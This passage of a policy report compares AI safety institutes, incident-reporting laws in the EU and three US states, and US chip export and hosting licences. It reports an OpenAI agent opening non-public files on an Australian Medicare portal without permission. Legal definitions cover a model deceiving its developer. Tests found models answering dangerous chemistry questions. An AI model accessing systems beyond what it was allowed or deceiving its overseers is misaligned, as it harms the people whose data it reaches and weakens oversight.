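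Emulation is therefore the best explanation for the institutes of 2023 and 2024, while learning and practical cooperation explain more of what came later. The appeal of joining the network can't be the whole explanation, since India has an institute but isn't a member. Britain, which had nobody to imitate, also had reasons unrelated to test results. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as central to Britain's attempt to keep a foothold in AI and play a different political role from the EU.

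An institute set up in imitation of others can still be useful, but it is more likely to exist mainly on paper. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* found that many institutes were still in early setup and warned that the stated goals of some might differ from what they visibly did. Araujo and colleagues report other criticisms of the model, including that institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and that close relations with AI companies could affect their impartiality.

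### What the new names changed

In 2025 both founders dropped the word "safety". The British body became the AI Security Institute and continued its testing programme. By 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. Its recent research compares the hacking abilities of open and closed models and includes a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. It still declines to act as a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to help industry agree on standards.

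The American change sounded much more drastic, but the renamed institute's tasks had much in common with its old work. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the center was to stay inside NIST, develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Its new tasks included looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems and resisting what the administration considered excessive regulation by other governments.

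The related AI Safety Consortium, a NIST forum of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, also lost "Safety" from its name in 2026. Yet its six new task groups include ones on risks and impacts, on bias and the limitations of generative tools, and on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It is hard to tell how much of this is new, because NIST had never published records of the consortium's work.

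The American center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that President Trump ordered agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The center has continued its technical work on dangerous capabilities. With the company Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model got about 67 percent. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports these results, which are Scale's own.

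The Associated Press reported in November, in an article carried by La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and that members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The center's director lost his job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope the arrangement will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings.

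CAISI's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although the United States has far more frontier developers. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not disclose the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

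The loss of published findings matters more for the spread of institutes than either name change. Other governments can learn from American testing only if they can see the results. Agencies with close ties to CAISI may still get them privately, but a country deciding whether to found an institute has less evidence than if the reports had continued.

The international network also changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are the same as in 2024 and include the United States. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, though no member has given that as the reason for the change. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice in evaluation, as the British institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions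 in AI measurement* (2026). This suggests that the network's technical cooperation has continued even though the politics have changed since it began.

### Testing by permission

The institutes were easy to set up because they have no legal power, but this also means companies can refuse to let them test a model. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Five months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies".

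Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed that it had lost all access, but the institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes his warning that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" can't assume any such outcome is permanent.

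Although Britain has the best-funded institute and close relations with Washington, the American government could still interrupt its work with a request. Smaller institutes would have less to offer in return for early access to models. They can test models whose weights anyone can download, or wait until a model goes on sale, but then they can't warn the developer before release.

### China's counterpart

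The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its organisers described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* translates the association's Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety.

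Singer and colleagues studied the association using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that, as of mid-2025, it did not test models itself. The association is a coalition of universities, research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, with its address at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science. Because it is a coalition, the government could support it without putting one institution in charge of AI safety.

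The study also describes in unusual detail how the idea reached China. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. China's participation in the Bletchley summit made the subject more respectable at home, and after Britain and the United States founded their institutes, well-connected Chinese experts set up a body through which China could talk to them. Singer and colleagues think that these experts sincerely worry about catastrophic risks, but that the government supported them mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The case is good evidence of emulation, and it shows that the people who promote an institution copied from abroad may have different motives from the government that approves it.

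Three of CnAISDA's members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have run safety evaluations, some of which tested whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes unclear, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai laboratory used Britain's Inspect software, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw its methods and choice of risks moving closer to those in Britain and the United States. The British testing method therefore reached China through a laboratory that could download the software, whereas CnAISDA copied the safety institutes' diplomatic role.

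CnAISDA has not fully obtained that role either. China did not join the international network at its start and was still not a member in July 2026. That month China launched a separate intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. The new organisation focuses more on development and access to AI than on testing models. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* lists Kenya among the founders, so Kenya belongs to both groups. A country with no frontier developer of its own loses little by joining both, and it stays in touch with the two governments whose companies build most of the advanced models.

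## How has incident reporting spread, and do the rules match?

Safety institutes learn about a model by testing it, usually with the developer's permission. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell governments about failures that happen outside testing. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such rules. Their deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, and the American and European definitions of an incident barely overlap.

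### What came from older industries

The EU borrowed from its own rules on medical devices, and the EU AI Act's *Article 73* cites the 2017 device regulation by number. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 if someone has died and within two in the most urgent cases. The device regulation sets the same three deadlines. Both laws let a company file an incomplete report first. Both also require it to tell the authorities before altering the product during an investigation in a way that might affect later findings about the cause.

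The rule about alterations suits devices better than software. A hospital can set a faulty device aside for inspectors, but an AI provider may want to change its system within hours to stop the harm. It may be unclear whether that change is a repair or part of the investigation.

New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, as some data protection and cybersecurity laws already did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach, and a 2022 American statute gives critical infrastructure companies the same period to report serious cyber incidents. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares the structure of the Illinois duty to state data-breach laws. The resemblance doesn't show where the deadline came from, because the figure was so common by 2026 that drafters could have taken it from many sources. In AI legislation, it first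 appeared in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, along with the "reasonable belief" test that New York and Illinois now use. New York also chose its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, and that department already takes 72-hour cyber notices from banks and insurers.

Aviation is the usual model for confidential reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The three state AI laws keep incident reports out of public records, but none of them stops a report from reaching the Attorney General, who can sue over a violation. The Attorney General receives every report directly in Illinois, while in California and New York a separate office receives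 it and may pass it on. A developer that reports promptly gets no immunity. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is at least not an admission of fault, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

In two of the states, at least, employees get more protection than companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they disclose a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois copied the ban and the anonymous channel, but the engrossed text of SB 315 (an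 official version produced as the bill moved through the legislature) lacks the rule on proof. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

### The duties side by side

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states |
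| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | None under the Code; fines for breaching the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation |
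| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

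In the three states, developers send a 24-hour warning to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. Every frontier developer must report, but the fines apply only to large ones, those with revenue above $500 million. A small developer could train a model above the compute threshold, fail to report a death and face no civil penalty under these acts, though it might well be liable under other laws.

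The deadlines also start at different moments. California's starts when a company discovers the incident, and Illinois's starts when the company reasonably believes that one has happened. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses reasonable belief, but alternatively allows 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has happened. A company might argue that this alternative lets it investigate first and start the 72 hours when it reaches a conclusion.

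European rules require reporting over a longer period. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), signatories of the Code must follow the first report with updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. They must also give the root cause and the chain of events, whereas an American developer can start with the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. European authorities also have more power to act on the reports they receive. Under Article 73, a national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures under EU product safety law, which can include withdrawing a product from the market.

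Several of these duties have barely begun. New York's applies from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but a table in the National Law Review dates its incident reporting from 2028. The engrossed bill starts the safety framework and audit duties in 2028 but sets no separate date for incident reports, so 2027 looks more likely for those.

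Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, then postponed the main rules on high-risk systems listed in the Act's annex until December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 73 is in a later chapter. Before the amendments passed, Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* had included incident reporting in the regime being postponed. In practice, incident reporting for these systems will probably start on the later date, because the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and the Office now receives the incident reports for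 those systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

South Korea, Vietnam and China have duties that are looser or cover different things, and none of the three uses the American definition. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of the most powerful systems to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry, but it sets no 72-hour or 15-day deadline for each incident. Vietnam's law requires companies to notify the authorities of serious incidents and leaves much of the procedure to government decrees. China's generative AI rules require providers to report illegal content they discover. Its general cybersecurity rules set deadlines of a few hours for major incidents, much shorter than those of any law in the table, but they cover network security rather than an AI system's behaviour.

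### One incident under five rules

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The table below applies the rules hypothetically to this incident. It shows the earliest and latest possible deadlines because the exact day in August is not given.

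| Rule and deadline | Would it cover the event? | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, 15 days | Only for a high-risk system and harm within the EU | 16 August | 15 September |
| EU Code, 5 days | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |
| California, 15 days | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
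| New York and Illinois, 72 hours, had they been in force | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September |
| All three states, 24 hours | Only if death or serious injury was imminent | 2 August | 1 September |

California's definition doesn't cover the event. The agent opened someone else's files, not a model's weights, and there is no sign that anyone was injured or that the harm approached 50 casualties or $1 billion. The only remaining category is deception, and opening files without permission doesn't establish that the agent deceived OpenAI, let alone in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their rules wouldn't have covered the event either.

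The Code is the best match because its cybersecurity category doesn't require an injury, but the AI Office would still have had to decide that the breach was serious and that a breach in Australia counted. If it had decided both, a report on 10 September would have been late no matter which day in August OpenAI learned of the breach. Under a 15-day rule, the same report would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of it on or after 26 August.

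All of these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. The Australian government heard about the event 84 days after it happened, and a shorter deadline would have cut only the delay after OpenAI found out. The Code tries to shorten the time before a developer finds out. The Future of Life Institute reports that signatories must watch outside sources such as the press and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report problems. The American states let the public report directly to the government, though officials may choose not to review these reports.

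None of the five rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, either. A report to California or the EU might never have reached the government whose files the agent opened. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the information to report a serious data breach, but in this case that organisation may not have known that anything had happened.

Legislators had reasons to define incidents narrowly. The laws are about catastrophes, and an office that received a report of every unauthorised login might miss the one that mattered. But the California Legislature said it wanted authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", and three of the four incident categories in SB 53 apply only after someone has been harmed, so they are poor at detecting emerging risks. Much of the value of aviation reporting comes from near misses, and the Medicare event was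 close to being one. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that became documented concerns in the year after SB 53 passed, and say that California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

### What different definitions do to the numbers

California must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Readers will be tempted to compare them with European figures. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 events occur in a year among systems that both the EU rules and California's law cover:

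- 70 breach fundamental rights, for instance by wrongly refusing people benefits;
- 20 seriously injure one person each, through bad medical advice;
- 8 are serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody;
- 2 involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk, without causing any harm.

The European rules would produce 98 reports and California's would produce two, and no event would be reported under both. The difference in totals doesn't show that California is safer than Europe.

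Even if the definitions were identical, a company operating in all three American states would report a single incident to each, and it could then appear in three summaries. Because the summaries are aggregated and anonymised, a researcher may not be able to tell whether they describe one event or three. Definitions also differ within SB 53, which has two. The one that determines which employees get whistleblower protection also covers thefts of model weights that cause only property damage, which a developer doesn't have to report to the state.

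The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to make such reports comparable. Its 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, such as what happened, what kind of system was involved, who was harmed and how badly. Governments can use the criteria in their own forms and keep their own laws, so the framework sets no deadlines or penalties. The OECD's definition of an incident covers much the same kinds of harm as the EU's: harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, and property or the environment. It isn't obvious which definition influenced the other, since the EU was drafting its law while the OECD was working on its definition.

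A common form makes records easier to combine, but it doesn't add incidents that nobody had to report. If California adopted all 29 criteria, its office would have better descriptions of the same two incidents in the example above. In Europe, Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) didn't appear until that September, and the guidance was still a draft. The Commission asked companies and others how the duty to report should work alongside other reporting regimes.

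### Accepting someone else's report

A government can reduce duplicate reports by accepting compliance with another government's rules. California's SB 53 allows this for federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and has reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal rule, the state treats it as complying with the state's reporting section. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks California law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become legally binding on any company that chose this route.

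New York and Illinois copied the idea but changed the terms. New York requires the developer to send it a copy of each incident report when sending the original to the federal government. California has no such condition, so it might not learn of incidents unless the federal government passed the reports on.

Illinois offers developers more, because one that uses its route counts as complying with the whole act, not just the part about incidents, to the extent that it meets the federal rule. But the federal rule must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal incident rule without that audit requirement could therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois.

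The federal FRONTIER Act might satisfy all three. According to the National Law Review, the bill would require independent audits and incident reports within 24 hours, but Congress hasn't passed it. The equivalence clauses would be more useful under the later proposal for a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place.

The states' clauses cover only federal rules, so a company can't meet California's reporting requirement by reporting to the EU. The EU's version likewise covers only EU rules. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of certain high-risk systems, or the system is a medical device, Article 73 requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Illinois's SB 3444 would have accepted EU safety requirements, but for protection from liability rather than for incident reporting.

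Mutual recognition would work well for incident reporting if countries defined incidents more similarly. At present, a European authority that accepted California's reports instead of requiring its own would learn of almost none of the harms it is supposed to investigate.

### Do reporting duties spread more easily than audits?

Incident reporting rules have so far spread further than audit rules. All three states require incident reports, but only Illinois requires annual audits of developers. The main reason is probably that reporting is easier to set up. An audit needs qualified auditors, a standard and access to the company, while a reporting duty needs a definition, a deadline and an office to receive the reports. Most governments already have an emergency agency or a cyber regulator that could receive them. Companies are also used to mandatory reporting, since California passed the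 first American data-breach notification law in 2002 and every state had one by 2018.

The burden on developers, however, depends heavily on how the rules define an incident. A duty that applies mainly after deaths, or after a model has deceived its own developer in a dangerous way, may produce no reports for years, so companies have little reason to fight it. If legislators widened it to include every serious intrusion by an AI agent, they might meet much more resistance, since each report could attract a lawsuit or an investigation. The easy spread of the present duty may therefore be weak evidence of how a stronger one would fare.

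The states copied the definition almost exactly but not the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California, though the amendments to New York's law otherwise brought it closer to California's. Companies can handle different deadlines more easily than different definitions. A company that reports everywhere within 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day limit too, but one that faced three definitions would have to judge every event three times. States can therefore compete to set the shortest deadline without upsetting companies much, and the federal bill would shorten it further, to 24 hours. But with a very short deadline, the first report will contain more guesswork.

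The duty to report AI incidents spreads between countries more easily than the reports themselves. An incident report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, whereas an audit can produce a published summary that any government may read. California's officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing an incident report, even with another part of the American government.

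This problem is most serious between the United States and China, which announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A channel between governments doesn't require companies to report anything, so each government can share only what it already knows. American state agencies may send their reports to the federal government, but the state laws don't provide for sending them any further. China's reporting rules focus on illegal content and network security. The two governments would also need to agree on which events to report. An intrusion by one country's AI agent into the other's systems would be the most useful event to report, but also the most embarrassing. Either government might also prefer to keep messages secret, so a lack of public information about the channel would not show whether it works.

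## Is compute licensing adopted by other countries or imposed on them?

Several governments have written their own rules on audits and incident reports, but most licensing of advanced computing power comes from the United States. The US rules bind companies in other countries whether or not those countries have passed similar ones.

### Export, hosting and training licences

The term "compute licensing" covers three kinds of permission. An export licence lets a supplier send advanced chips to a particular country or customer. A hosting licence lets a data centre provide computing power to certain customers. A training licence would let a developer train a model above a certain size.

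The United States has required export licences for advanced AI chips since 2022, and since November 2026 it has in effect required hosting licences too. No government appears to require a training licence, and the compute thresholds in American state laws and the EU's AI Act don't amount to one. China comes closest, because companies there must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public, although this requirement covers releasing a service rather than training a model.

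Companies and senators have proposed training licences or similar rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft proposed licences for such models and for the data centres that run them. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have required developers to go through a federal evaluation programme after training an advanced system but before deploying it. Congress enacted neither the framework nor the bill. Critics objected that licences would protect companies that already had the money and lawyers to get them.

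### The American rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued controls on advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those controls a year later. By 2026, according to Legal 500, suppliers needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China or certain other restricted countries, wherever the chips were delivered.

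Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company could not buy the best chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia, but it was unclear whether it could rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, and companies built data centres there to provide computing power to customers in China.

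The Biden administration responded in its last days with a much broader scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. A customer could get up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without a licence, which the White House estimated was roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that larger data centres could seek an approved status if they took on security obligations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

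They never had to, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that industry had protested, as had American partners and allies, many of which were outside the top tier.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule had taken over part of the 2023 licence requirement for supplying Chinese companies abroad. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, it became unclear whether the older requirement still applied. About a year later, BIS issued guidance confirming that suppliers did need a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and that the guidance let data centres keep using them.

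The US loosened its policy towards China itself in one respect in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, with conditions on supply, volume and customer screening (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In the same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over cloud access to chips (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but the Senate has not passed it.

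BIS issued an interim final rule anyway. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments accepted until January. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a narrower scheme. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the agency to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

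### How the November 2026 rule works

The main control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to a supplier when four things are true:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. That data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
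4. The supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

The supplier then needs a licence. The only notable exemption is for computing power used exclusively by commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

The same control also works as a licence requirement for hosting. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it never imported anything. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions", according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

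TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 16,000. The exact figure is 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96. A data centre can therefore give restricted customers access to 757 H100s without reaching the limit, and the 758th takes it over. With newer chips the number is much smaller, as the National Law Review's estimates show:

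| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the earlier one measured a customer's purchases in a year and the new one measures the access that a data centre provides. The new limit of 12 million TPP is still low for training. It equals 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, and hardware running at that speed without interruption would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than four years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. BIS says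 it is also concerned about companies running advanced models, which takes far less computing power than training them.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't get under the limit by dividing chips between them. Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if the link is only digital. Two sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers would have 6.3 million TPP apiece, which is under the limit, but if they were linked their total of 12.7 million would be over it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the capacity for these customers separate from the rest.

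In practice, the controls rely mainly on customer checks. A supplier has to get records of how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The checks also have to look beyond the immediate customer. Holland & Knight explain that a company with no Chinese owner still falls under the restrictions if it rents chips to train models for a Chinese company.

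BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion to restricted countries unusually high there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while its Malaysian competitor must apply for one. Either company needs a licence under section 744.24 if it serves Chinese customers above the limit.

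BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule to mean that suppliers always needed a licence if a restricted company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That share would meet the 50 percent test but might exceed the new limit. In a data centre with 2,000 H100s, 49 percent is 980 chips, or about 15.5 million TPP.

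The legal basis for hosting licences is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. A court ruling that BIS had exceeded its authority would threaten hosting licences more than the older controls on shipments.

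### How American law follows a chip abroad

Many of the chips covered by these rules never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them there, but a factory in Taiwan makes them, and other companies may put them into servers elsewhere. Normally, only the governments of Taiwan and Malaysia would regulate a sale from one to the other.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority over foreign-made chips from the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machines, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips. The version for these chips applies to every destination, and BIS kept that version when it rescinded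 the Diffusion Rule.

A chip that is subject to American law remains so even if a Taiwanese company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review (2026). US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but a company can't rely on that exemption if it knows of a use that section 744.24 restricts. A foreign company that breaks these rules can lose access to American goods.

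The United States can impose these licensing rules without another government's consent. A Malaysian data centre that applies to BIS for a licence is obeying US law, and Malaysia has not adopted a policy. It would be misleading to say that compute licensing has spread to Malaysia, or to the roughly 40 countries that already needed export licences. A better test is whether a government has made its own rules, and what would happen to them if Washington withdrew its controls.

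### Malaysia, the Netherlands, Japan and the Emirates

Malaysia has done the most to support the American chip controls. Since July 2025 it has required permits for the export, transit or transshipment of any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the permit requirement followed pressure from Washington. The requirement applies to chips leaving Malaysia and does not limit whom a Malaysian data centre may serve.

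On 12 November 2026, a few days before BIS released its new rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would also have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. He said that some people had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. He said the American authorities "can always check with the government for us to confirm". After the BIS rule took effect, he said the duty would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The government expects to put its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

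These are Malaysian measures, but US chip controls determine much of what they cover. If the United States lifted those controls, the chip disclosure duty would remain in Malaysian law but would no longer cover any chips. The electricity disclosures also serve a domestic purpose, because Malaysia plans to charge data centres for power capacity they reserve but don't use.

The Netherlands and Japan have made more independent rules, though these cover chip-making machines rather than chips. Both governments reached an understanding with the United States in early 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for some of the advanced lithography machines made by ASML, a Dutch company that dominates the market for them. Neither government named China in its rule, although it was widely understood that sales to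 China were the issue. Each government decides on licence applications itself, and its list would stay in force if the United States dropped its controls.

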